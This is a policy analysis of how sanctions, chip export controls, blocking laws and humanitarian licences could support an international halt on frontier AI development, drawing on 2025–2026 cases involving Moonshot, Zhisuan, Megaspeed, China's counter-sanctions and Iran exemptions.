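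Two other things probably helped protect Moonshot from sanctions. First, American companies increasingly choose Kimi because it is cheaper, and an asset freeze would leave them unsure whether they could keep using it. The administration also supports open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Second, Kimi K3 looked less dangerous than its reputation suggested. That July, British and American government testers found that its hacking skills were well below those of other frontier models, as Axios noted, so officials could wait without much risk. Governments enforcing a halt would want to act at that stage, while a model is still behind, but that is also when the case for accepting the downsides of sanctions is weakest.

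### A law against stealing trade secrets

The United States could sanction AI companies under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023. The law requires the president to sanction foreign people and companies that knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. For a company, the president must choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve, but can waive them in the national interest. The State Department first used the law in February 2026, against Operation Zero, a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools stolen from an American defence contractor.

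In the second use, on 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, an AI start-up founded by former Google engineer Linwei Ding, along with the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related entities. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding had taken over two thousand pages of confidential files from Google's network between May 2022 and April 2023, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake.

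The penalties are close to those a halt regime would want. The notice in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) sets out five for the MiraclePlus funds:

- a freeze on their property and a ban on dealing with them, except to import goods
- a limit of $10 million a year on loans from American financial institutions
- a ban on foreign-exchange transactions within American jurisdiction
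- a ban on payments through banks within American jurisdiction
- a ban on significant American investment in their shares or debt

Some people can wind down their dealings until 19 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reported.

Sanctioning the investor as well as the start-up should make other funds ask where a founder's technology came from. But the direct effect on Chinese AI is probably small. MiraclePlus backs young companies, and seed investors seldom own half of a company, so OFAC's 50 percent rule would not block most of its other start-ups. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" and said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

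Applying the same law to Moonshot would be harder. Google kept secret the files that Ding took, whereas Anthropic sells its model's answers to anyone with an account. Collecting those answers under false identities breaks the terms of service, but a court might not call it theft of a trade secret. This is presumably one reason supporters of the pending bill want a separate law. Even a clear case can be hard to prove. A jury convicted Ding of both economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January, but the judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The government is appealing the dismissal.

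A halt regime could reuse the list of penalties, but its members would need a law that made training a forbidden model grounds for freezing assets. Zhisuan's backers are under sanctions because of where its technology came from, and a laboratory that trained a forbidden model using only its own ideas would not have stolen anything.

### Pressure on the landlords

For years Chinese developers could avoid the ban on importing Nvidia's best chips by renting them in other countries, because US rules generally did not treat rental as an export. In November 2026 the US government tried to close this gap by making the supply of chips depend on who would rent them.

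The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs an American licence to provide covered chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H800 at 16-bit precision scores

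989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

so the threshold equals about 760 H800s. At 25 per cent utilisation, that many chips would need about 14 months to train a model the size of GLM-5, and almost 17 years for a run of 10^26 operations. They could finish a run at MIRI's limit in about two months. The threshold would seriously hamper a company trying to keep up with the frontier, but a halt regime would have to set it much lower.

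The rule is hard to evade. It adds together data centres that share work over a network, so a provider cannot get around it by splitting one customer between two linked buildings. It also covers chips that a provider bought for another purpose and later rented to Chinese customers. A laboratory might still rent a small amount of computing power from each of several unconnected providers. That would be enough for experiments and for serving customers, but slow links between sites would hamper a single large training run.

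Landlords that already had large Chinese customers on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This works like a secondary sanction. Take a Malaysian company that earns $50 million a year from a Chinese laboratory and expects to earn $600 million over the next few years by buying new American chips for other customers. By the bank's calculation described earlier, it should drop the laboratory if it thinks the chance of losing the new chips is above

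50 ÷ 600 ≈ 8 per cent

The real chance is probably much higher than that. A firm that rents out computing power has to ask an American supplier for its next shipment of chips, and the supplier has to ask what they are for, whereas a bank can hope that the Treasury never notices one account among thousands. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether some past deals were lawful, which will worry these firms further.

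The legal basis differs from that of a bank sanction, because Washington claims authority over the chip wherever it is. The threat works only if the firm renting out the chips wants more of them. A firm that has all it needs can serve a Chinese laboratory until the hardware wears out, much as Bank of Kunlun kept serving Iran once it had no American accounts left to lose. In time, the firm might also buy from Huawei.

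Under the rule, suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. This gives an American cloud company in Malaysia an advantage over its local competitors. Announcing the rule, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said that the US government wanted the world to adopt American technology. It also stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the text.

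### Megaspeed and Alibaba's deposit

Four days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. Six belong to the group around Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The department will normally refuse licences to supply any of them. Alibaba says Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions" (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing.

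A developer can finance chips it does not own by paying for computing power in advance. In January 2024 Apex, Alibaba's Singapore unit, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed. That June it paid up to nearly $474 million in advance, secured by assets of Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix. Within a week Megaspeed began to import Nvidia chips, according to customs data cited in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). A person close to Alibaba described the payment as the kind of deposit young cloud companies commonly require before they buy hardware. At $2 per chip-hour, the full $474 million would pay for two runs of 10^26 operations.

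Renting chips abroad in this way was widely thought to be legal at the time. Commerce instead cited the risk that the companies would pass advanced chips on to unauthorised users. It has not published the findings that led it to list Apex.

Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The listing came 17 months later. Bessent said publicly that Commerce had acted late. Trump acknowledged the tension between Treasury and Commerce and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Waiting had become harder by November because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and members of Congress were demanding tougher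 rules.

A Singapore firm that rents out computing power and one small Alibaba subsidiary were also safer targets than DeepSeek. The listing does not include Alibaba itself, and Southeast Asian governments have much less power to retaliate than China has. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) quotes Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, as saying, "We do not enforce America's export controls." But his government helps American officials with their checks and investigates breaches of its own laws. A halt regime could get substantial help from a country like Singapore without persuading it to join.

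### The delays

Reuters reported in November 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was behind schedule and that Moonshot thought the time between its releases could grow from six months to twelve or more. Z.ai's delay had already happened, but it concerns one model from one company, and developers everywhere miss their own deadlines. Moonshot's slowdown is a forecast. Its main releases have been about six months apart, with Kimi K2.5 released in January 2026 and K3 by July. Moonshot may also have reasons to sound pessimistic, since predicting delays lowers investors' expectations and strengthens its case for more chips from the state.

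The November measures cannot explain much of either delay. GLM-5.5 was already late, and firms that rent computing power to large Chinese customers have until February to get their licences. Z.ai's listing is not a good explanation either, because Z.ai released four models in the thirteen months after it, and Moonshot, which has not been listed, also expects delays. If American policy is responsible, the most likely cause is the shortage of advanced chips that affects all Chinese developers.

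That shortage is real. Z.ai was rationing subscriptions ten months before the report on GLM-5.5, and chips that are serving customers can't train the next model at the same time. But American developers have also made distillation harder. They close suspicious accounts and hide parts of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic refuses service to companies under majority Chinese ownership. A developer that relied on answers from American models would need more time to produce its own examples. Private companies adopted these safeguards, so any resulting delay can't be credited to a sanctions programme.

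A shortage of computing power should delay the first and largest stage of training and make companies ration their services, while a shortage of good answers to copy should harm the later stages most. The two causes also reinforce each other, because a company that can no longer copy needs more chips for its own experiments. Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the delay each has caused. The coming year should help, since the safeguards were in place before November and any further slowdown after February would point towards the new rule.

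### Would freezing the laboratories' money do more?

Supporters of financial sanctions can argue that Washington has used its weakest measure against Z.ai and has not yet used its strongest, an asset freeze. A freeze would cut the company off from American investors and customers and make foreign banks wary of it. Laboratories that lose money every year have to keep raising more, and foreign investors might avoid a blocked company. If Congress provided a legal basis, the threat would also cover developers that commit no theft and smuggle no chips.

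But Z.ai's finances suggest that China would replace much of the money. Three cities provided it with 1.8 billion yuan within about two months of its listing, when it was much less well known than it is now. A final training run the size of GLM-5's costs very little by a government's standards, and a state that has put hundreds of billions of yuan into chips can also afford the far larger bill for experiments and staff. Yuan raised at home, however, cannot buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell.

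A freeze would also work poorly against open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy once the developer has published one. Sanctions can stop payments to the developer but can't stop people from using the model. A freeze would also hurt American companies that had built products on Kimi, and cautious ones would probably drop it even if the law let them keep it. The United States has meanwhile lost a tool that would be useful in a halt, because the November rule abolished an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025.

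China could also retaliate, and that prospect was enough to protect DeepSeek from a much milder measure. If Washington threatens Moonshot and doesn't follow through, its next threat will be less believable.

On this record, restricting chips and the firms that rent them out looks more promising than freezing a laboratory's bank account. Financial sanctions would add most where a developer has to send a large sum across a border to obtain computing power. The Entity List entry stops American technology from reaching Apex, but it would not by itself stop Alibaba from paying another deposit to a different provider. Freezing the assets of the company that pays, and threatening to sanction the banks that carry the payment, could stop it.

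## Retaliation and blocking laws: the European Union and China

A government that wants its companies to ignore American sanctions can punish those that comply, set up a way to trade without dollars, or hurt the United States until it backs down. The European Union tried the first two after 2018 and achieved very little. China has tried all three, and in November 2025 the United States suspended an export rule six weeks after it took effect.

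### Europe's blocking statute

The EU passed its blocking statute in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. After President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, the European Commission added the reimposed Iran sanctions to the statute from 7 August 2018. This barred European companies from complying with those sanctions unless the Commission gave permission, which it could do if not complying would seriously damage a company. European courts could not enforce American judgments based on the sanctions, and companies could sue anyone who caused them losses by applying the sanctions.

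A blocking law adds a term to the bank's calculation described earlier. A company now stays in the sanctioned country when

π + r × F > p × L

where F is the penalty at home for leaving and r is the chance of receiving it. The EU left penalties to its member states, and Germany's maximum fine was €500,000. The French oil company Total had spent less than €40 million on an Iranian gas project by May 2018. American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing, and it had over $10 billion of capital in the United States. Even a 1 per cent chance of losing that capital would cost $100 million on average, so a fine of Germany's size was irrelevant. Total left in August.

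Daimler dropped its Iranian plans in the week the statute took effect, and SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks that November without any order from the EU. Trade between the EU and Iran fell from about €18 billion in 2018 to about €5 billion in 2019.

A company could also drop an Iranian customer without admitting that sanctions were the reason. Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the Iranian bank Melli in November 2018, and Melli sued. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but must prove that it was not obeying the US sanctions if the evidence suggests that it was. The court also told the German court to consider whether keeping the customer would cause Telekom disproportionate losses. That test gave the strongest defence to companies most exposed to US penalties, such as Telekom, whose parent group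 made about half its revenue in the United States.

### One transaction through INSTEX

France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX in January 2019 to let companies trade with Iran without sending money there. Suppose a German company sells medicine to an Iranian hospital, and an Italian company buys pistachios from an Iranian farm for the same sum. The Italian buyer would pay the German seller through INSTEX, and the hospital would pay the farm through a partner body in Iran. No bank would have to carry a payment across the Iranian border.

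This works only if Europe buys as much from Iran as it sells. Europe had mainly bought oil, but Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* notes that those purchases ended in May 2019, when Washington cancelled its waivers. That year the EU exported about €4.4 billion of goods to Iran and imported about €0.7 billion, so INSTEX could have matched at most a sixth of those exports with imports.

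INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of about €500,000 worth of blood-treatment medicine in March 2020. That amount would have bought about two of the AI servers that the Indian drug company shipped to Russia. The ten European governments that owned INSTEX closed it in March 2023.

The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) accused Iran of blocking further deals for political reasons, despite strong demand from European exporters. According to the Financial Tribune, Iran's foreign ministry replied that the Europeans had never put money or long-term credit into INSTEX. Iran's refusals probably explain why INSTEX handled one deal rather than several dozen. But without oil sales or credit, it could not have replaced much of the lost trade even if Iran had cooperated fully.

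### China's counter-sanctions laws

China began building its own defences in 2020. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes the main laws:

- The Unreliable Entity List (September 2020) lets the commerce ministry restrict the trade, investment and travel of foreign companies that cut off Chinese ones without a commercial reason.
- The Blocking Rules (January 2021) let the ministry forbid anyone in China to carry out a particular foreign sanction.
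- The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (June 2021) lets the government retaliate against foreign sanctions, and lets Chinese companies sue businesses that apply them.

The State Council, China's cabinet, added two decrees in April 2026. One creates a "Malicious Entity List" for foreigners who promote sanctions that China considers improper, and the other lets officials investigate and punish threats to supply chains. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds that the decrees mostly organise and expand existing powers, although Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) notes that violations can now be crimes.

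China first used its Blocking Rules on 2 May 2026, more than five years after issuing them. The ministry forbade compliance with American sanctions on five private refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. The order also binds foreigners in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). A foreign bank in Shanghai now breaks Chinese law if it closes a refinery's account and risks an American penalty if it keeps the account open. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* (2026) suggests that such a bank ask the Chinese ministry for an exemption or OFAC for a licence. Like the EU, China needs such exemptions because its own large banks could lose their dollar accounts if it enforced the rules strictly.

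Chinese courts may make it much more expensive to comply with US sanctions. In July 2023 Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, sent about $40 million through two American banks to an oil trader in Hong Kong, but the money never arrived. OFAC sanctioned the trader in February 2024, and the banks told Haiyue that the money was frozen or had gone to OFAC. Haiyue is suing the banks' Chinese subsidiaries for the full sum plus interest. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai have accepted the cases but not decided them. If Haiyue wins, the penalty for complying (F in the formula) could equal the whole payment.

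China can also withhold evidence. In May 2026 it banned anyone in the country from helping with an EU subsidy investigation in which officials had reportedly demanded records from Chinese banks. A halt regime tracing a laboratory's chip purchases would need similar records.

### Yuan payments

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015, settles international payments in yuan. It handled 182.8 trillion yuan ($27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). That is more than the 180.2 trillion yuan China Daily gives for all of 2025.

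Dollar clearing is still far larger. CHIPS, the main private system for large dollar payments, averaged $2.21 trillion a working day in early 2026, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026). At that rate, it handles as much in 13 working days as CIPS did in ten months. CIPS still depends on SWIFT to carry the messages for many of its payments (FXC Intelligence, 2026), so it is only partly independent of Western infrastructure.

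CIPS is more useful to a sanctioned laboratory than these totals suggest. In May 2026 it handled the equivalent of $99 billion a day, so the $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre would be less than half a day's traffic. The laboratory would have more trouble finding a chip supplier that wanted yuan and, as Russian importers discovered, a bank willing to risk its dollar accounts.

### The exchange of autumn 2025

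China's retaliation has influenced Washington more than its laws or payment system have. The clearest case began when Washington changed the Entity List, which until then had let a listed company keep buying American technology through a new subsidiary abroad.

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Under its notice in the Federal Register (2025), an exporter unsure who owned a customer had to find out or apply for a licence, and could be liable for an illegal sale even if it had made an honest mistake.

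China announced a much broader set of controls on 9 October, covering rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets and some chip-making materials. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and it already required licences to export seven of the metals. The October measures added five more, along with processing technology and some battery materials.

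They also reached goods made outside China. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need the ministry's permission to export certain magnets, chip materials and parts if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. A $1 million component containing $1,000 of these metals would need permission. The American threshold that let TSMC keep supplying Huawei in 2019 was 25 per cent. China also adopted its own 50 per cent ownership rule. It would generally refuse permission for military uses, and would decide case by case on materials for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. The notice's rules on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December.

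Trump responded the next day by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. He met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, and from 10 November the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and China suspended its October controls. China kept its licence requirements for the first seven metals, and the United States kept its chip controls.

China may have had reasons for the October measures besides retaliation. Ten days is little time to draft such detailed rules, so officials had probably prepared them earlier. The ministry justified the measures by saying that foreigners were passing Chinese rare earths to military users, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). But the suspensions began together and were due to end together, which suggests that the two governments made each suspension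 a condition of the other.

The Federal Register notice (2025) that suspended the American rule also scheduled its return on 10 November 2026, so Washington would have to act again to keep it suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the date to 10 January 2027, and China extended the suspension of its rare earth controls to match, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. China also extended by two months another suspension, which since the truce had spared 16 American companies and organisations on its export control list (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)).

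Despite the truce, China added ten American companies to its export control list on 22 June 2026, after the United States expanded its own list of Chinese military companies. Chinese exporters may not sell the ten companies goods with both civilian and military uses, and people in other countries may not pass on such goods made in China to them, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Most of the ten make drones, vehicles or other military equipment, but two, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to end American dependence on Chinese rare earths. The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* notes that MP Materials relied on a Chinese company's help to develop its California mine. Listing these two companies may therefore help China keep the leverage it used in October.

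### When a threat is credible

A government will carry out a sanction, and keep it in place, only if it expects to gain more than it loses:

B > C + q × R

Here B is the value the sanctioning state places on the sanction's effect, C is the direct cost to its own economy, q is the chance that the target retaliates, and R is the harm if it does. If the target can work out that a threat fails this test, it will ignore the threat.

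The ownership rule failed this test once China had retaliated. The rule closed a loophole in an existing list, and the Commerce Department estimated that suspending it would save only 245 licence applications in a year. The real effect would have been larger, because many exporters would have dropped doubtful customers without applying. But losing Chinese rare earths would have harmed the car, weapons and electronics industries. China earns only about $3 billion a year from exporting rare earth magnets, less than a thousandth of its total exports, so it could threaten enormous damage while losing little export income in the short term. The same fear of retaliation kept the United States from listing DeepSeek.

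Europe, by contrast, could have retaliated against American companies after 2018, but only by risking a trade war with its largest export market to protect trade with a much smaller one. Washington therefore had little reason to expect retaliation, and q was close to zero.

Even China does not retaliate automatically. The day after the United States listed Alibaba's subsidiary in November 2026, China announced that it would keep its ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States suspended until late January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Officials may have decided on the extension before they knew of the listing, but they did not withdraw it.

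Members of a halt would put a far higher value on B. The United States gave up the ownership rule to avoid an industrial crisis, but a government convinced that a non-member's ASI would kill everyone should accept almost any industrial loss to prevent its development. The 2025 exchange is therefore weak evidence of how members committed to a halt would behave. They would still have to convince the target that they would accept such losses.

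### Sharing the cost among members

According to the middle-power draft, joint penalties would spread retaliation across the coalition. Suppose ten members each value a sanction at $10 billion and each lose $2 billion by imposing it, and the target can retaliate with $60 billion of harm. If the target spreads that harm evenly, each member loses another $6 billion but still has a net gain of $2 billion, so none has a reason to leave the coalition.

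But the target decides where the harm falls. If it puts all $60 billion on one member, that member is $52 billion worse off and will want to leave. The other nine each gain $8 billion, or $72 billion in total, so they could compensate that member and still come out ahead. The coalition holds if they have agreed to pay before the retaliation comes. If the target can do more than $80 billion of harm, compensation can't hold the coalition together, because the members would lose overall however they divided the losses.

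On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, because it feared that the company's production would move abroad. Four days later China retaliated by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Carmakers in several other European countries began to run short of simple chips, which gave them a reason to want the Dutch order lifted. The Dutch minister suspended the order in November, citing progress in talks with China. A Dutch court had separately suspended the company's Chinese chief executive and put the owner's voting rights under an administrator, and the minister's decision did not reverse those measures. The owner is now suing Nexperia in China for about $1.2 billion.

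In 2021 China blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. China also pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts, so the dispute affected German manufacturers too. The EU brought a trade complaint and later passed a law for collective countermeasures, but Lithuania itself set up the first large aid scheme for the affected companies, worth €130 million. Taiwan offered investment and credit.

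Coalitions can bear very large losses when their members care enough. Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to the EU in 2022, and EU governments set aside more than €500 billion between late 2021 and early 2023 to protect households and companies from high energy prices. They still kept their sanctions on Russia and added to them. But they were responding to a war on their border, while a halt regime would ask voters to pay for protection from a harm that had not yet happened.

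Rare earths would be harder to deal with than gas or Lithuanian exports, because cutting off ten buyers hurts China little more than cutting off one. In the example, if losing rare earths costs each member $9 billion, every member ends up $1 billion behind, however many join. A coalition could reduce the loss with shared stockpiles and by buying from mines elsewhere. Members that still received the materials might also pass them to members that did not. China's October rules already addressed this by requiring each seller to warn the next buyer in writing that exporting the goods again required a permit.

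A coalition has a better chance of deterring retaliation in ordinary trade. A target that stops buying one country's wine or coal can usually find another supplier, sometimes in a country allied with the first. If all the likely suppliers belong to the coalition, retaliation hurts the target more and becomes less likely. Members of a halt regime would also have already stopped training frontier models, so a shortage of materials for the most advanced AI chips would hurt them less than it would hurt the United States today, but a shortage of magnets for cars and missiles would hurt them just as much.

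## Licences for permitted AI tools: lessons from exemptions in past sanctions

Sanctions strict enough to stop a frontier AI project could also stop a hospital in the same country from using AI to read X-rays. To preserve such uses, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for explicit exemptions for AI built for one application, such as self-driving cars. Under Article IV of MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the governing council could add exemptions by a two-thirds vote, including for medical technology. An exempted project could train above the limit of 10^24 operations under supervision.

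But these exemptions are for members. Article I allows only members to carry out AI work that needs international supervision, or to own chips that could lead to ASI if nobody supervised them. Non-members "are denied such access for the safety of the Parties". Under the notes to Article VI, a non-member could still rent chips in a member state, where inspectors would monitor them, although members could ban this too. A hospital in a non-member state might therefore get its X-ray tool through a foreign data centre. The draft does not explain who would approve the service, or how a bank would know that it was allowed to process the payment.

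Governments have faced the same problem with internet services, aid and medicine. They usually write an exemption into the sanctions or issue a general licence, but often much of the permitted trade has not taken place.

### Internet tools for Iran

In 2014 OFAC issued General License D-1, which let companies supply Iranians with many of the services, programs and devices that people use to communicate online, but companies still withheld many of them. Rostami (2017), in *Access to Information*, listed Google's Android development products and Oracle's database software among the products Iranians could not get, and noted that the licence covered many such items. Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Apple's App Store also left the Iranian market, according to NIAC's *The Impact of U.S. Sanctions on Internet Access in Iran*.

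The licence itself was part of the problem. OFAC did not update it for more than eight years (Gibson Dunn, 2022), and the licence did not cover cloud hosting. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Treasury's New General License D2 Advances Internet Freedom in Iran* explained that this omission was especially harmful because many tools for evading censorship now run on cloud services.

In September 2022, during mass protests in Iran, OFAC replaced General License D-1 with General License D-2. The U.S. Treasury said the new licence added social media, video conferencing and the cloud services that support them. The National Law Review reported that it also covered learning platforms and automated translation, and had no expiry date. In May 2024 OFAC moved the licence's terms into the permanent Iran regulations, according to *OFAC FAQ 1110*.

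Months after the new licence appeared, NIAC complained that many technology companies had still not used it. OFAC had to publish more guidance, including on how companies could get paid. Later, the Tehran E-Commerce Association checked the 531 web domains that Adobe's services need. Payande's *Breaking the Web* reported that at least 60 were unreachable from Iran because Amazon's cloud blocked them over sanctions, and that Iran's own censors blocked others.

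Access to AI tools has been no better. In *The Right to Science Under Siege*, Jafarbeklou (2026) reports testing several services from home connections in Tehran in December 2025. Google's Gemini and NotebookLM refused access, as did Docker, which programmers use to package and share software. She blames overcompliance, which is probably part of the reason. But the licence is about communication, and a company could reasonably doubt that it covers an AI research assistant. A message that a country is "not supported" also doesn't explain why the company blocked access. Her tests are therefore better evidence of what Iranian researchers could use than of what the licence allowed.

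### Aid under UN sanctions

In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian aid from all UN asset freezes. Governments must permit the payments, goods and services that this aid requires. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions* (Debarre, 2024) explains that the exemption covers only certain organisations, such as UN agencies and charities that take part in UN aid plans. These organisations must make reasonable efforts to prevent sanctioned people from benefiting.

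The exemption seemed to work at first. In the following months, the Norwegian Refugee Council found that banks investigated 40 per cent fewer of its payments. But by November 2023, although the legal text had not changed, it was reporting a 300 per cent rise in refusals and similar obstacles. If both figures measure the same thing, and the rise started from the lower level, 100 problem payments fell to 60 and then rose to 240. CSIS's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* links the rise to new conflicts, including the war in Gaza, which made banks more nervous.

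Afghanistan had its own UN exemption from December 2021, as well as American general licences, but the UN still flew $1.8 billion in cash into the country in 2022, according to Swissinfo. Sanctions were one reason, and a desperate shortage of banknotes was another.

The UN Security Council at first limited the humanitarian exemption from its Islamic State and al-Qaida sanctions to two years, because some governments feared that armed groups would divert the aid. Aid organisations, governments and UN sanctions experts then reported no evidence of diversion, and the council made the exemption indefinite in December 2024 (IPI Global Observatory, *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime*, 2024). The finding is more credible because the UN experts shared it, since they had no reason to overlook diversion, whereas aid organisations risk losing donors if they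 find it.

### Medicine for Iran

American sanctions on Iran have long exempted food and medicine, but Cheraghali (2013), in *Impacts of international sanctions on Iranian pharmaceutical market*, found that restrictions on payments and insurance forced Iranian companies to pay cash in advance. Setayesh and Mackey (2016), in *Addressing the impact of economic sanctions on Iranian drug shortages*, estimated that 6 million patients had limited access to treatment. A UN rapporteur quoted in *Assessment of the Effects of Economic Sanctions on Iranians’ Right to Health* found that the newest medicines were hit hardest, because Western companies held the patents and nobody else could supply them. Advanced AI services also come from a few companies, so they would be equally hard to replace.

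To solve the payment problem, Switzerland began work in late 2018 on a channel through which Swiss companies could sell food and medicine to Iran. According to the Swiss government's *Payment mechanism for humanitarian supplies to Iran to take effect* (2020), exporters and banks would give the economics ministry details of their Iranian partners and transactions. The ministry would check these and share them with the US Treasury, which would assure the banks that the payments were lawful.

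A trial payment in January 2020 covered about €2.3 million of cancer and transplant drugs. The European Leadership Network pointed out that the channel had processed nothing else three months later, although Covid-19 had by then killed more than 6,000 Iranians. RFE/RL reported that the first regular transaction came only in July. Even so, the channel had done more business by that month than INSTEX ever did. According to Crisis Group, the Swiss foreign minister later said the channel "hasn't been used enough" because transfers of funds still needed American approval.

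### Why lawful trade stops

Overcompliance is the common obstacle in these cases. To the expected penalty in the earlier calculation, a lawful customer adds the cost of checking. The bank will serve the customer only if its profit is larger than the two together:

π > c + p × L

where c is the cost of checking and p is now the chance of a penalty for an honest mistake.

Suppose an American cloud company could earn $5,000 a year from a hospital in a non-member state, but would have to spend $3,000 checking it. The company also sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that would cost it $100 million. That is an expected penalty of $10,000, so it refuses the hospital. If the government promised not to punish honest mistakes, the expected penalty would disappear and the company would accept. Even with that promise, it would still refuse a student who brings in $20 a year and costs $50 to check,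 which is why companies block whole countries.

Heavier penalties make overcompliance worse, and states enforcing a halt would probably want very heavy ones. Jafarbeklou notes that Iranian students get around the blocks with unverified tools that can expose their data. Under a halt, overcompliance could push hospitals and universities into the same hidden channels that a banned laboratory uses, which would make the laboratory harder to find.

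### What made exemptions work better

Written assurances reduce the penalty that banks and companies expect. When a bank held up an aid group's payment to Yemen, it released the money after the group met its compliance chief and explained Resolution 2664 and the matching American licences. Debarre suggests going further with "letters of comfort", in which the government promises banks that it will not pursue them for agreed activities and will reduce penalties for accidental breaches. Jafarbeklou wants OFAC to send such letters to major technology companies.

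Clear lists of what is permitted make compliance checks cheaper for banks. Banks consulted for the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Recommendations to address derisking of humanitarian transfers* asked for the same exemptions across all sanctions, written in simple and concise language. The EU has come fairly close, with humanitarian exemptions in 34 of its 41 sanctions programmes, 31 of which copy the wording of the UN Security Council resolution exactly. Even so, a study described in the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *UNSC extends humanitarian carve out* found that banks apply the resolution inconsistently.

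A named payment channel gives wary banks a route that the sanctioning government has already approved. The Swiss case suggests that this helps little if each transfer must still wait for another decision.

Companies also need time and predictable terms. Debarre argues that the exemption's two-year limit discouraged banks and officials from changing their practices, since it might soon lapse. One aid organisation told her that an exemption for Somalia adopted in 2010 had only recently changed how companies behaved. A halt regime could not wait that long, so it should publish its licence before its sanctions take effect. The United States gave similar notice in January 2024, when it announced sanctions on Yemen's Houthi movement 30 days in advance so that banks and aid groups could prepare. However, a laboratory could use a similar notice period to move its money.

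### A sample licence

The table outlines a general licence that members of a halt regime could issue for customers in non-member states. The computing limits come from MIRI's draft, which lets members train with up to 10^22 operations without approval and requires them to report larger runs in advance. The other terms are invented for illustration.

| Term | Proposed rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
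| Eligible uses | A published list of single-purpose tools, such as medical imaging, crop-disease detection and weather forecasting | Companies can check a customer quickly |
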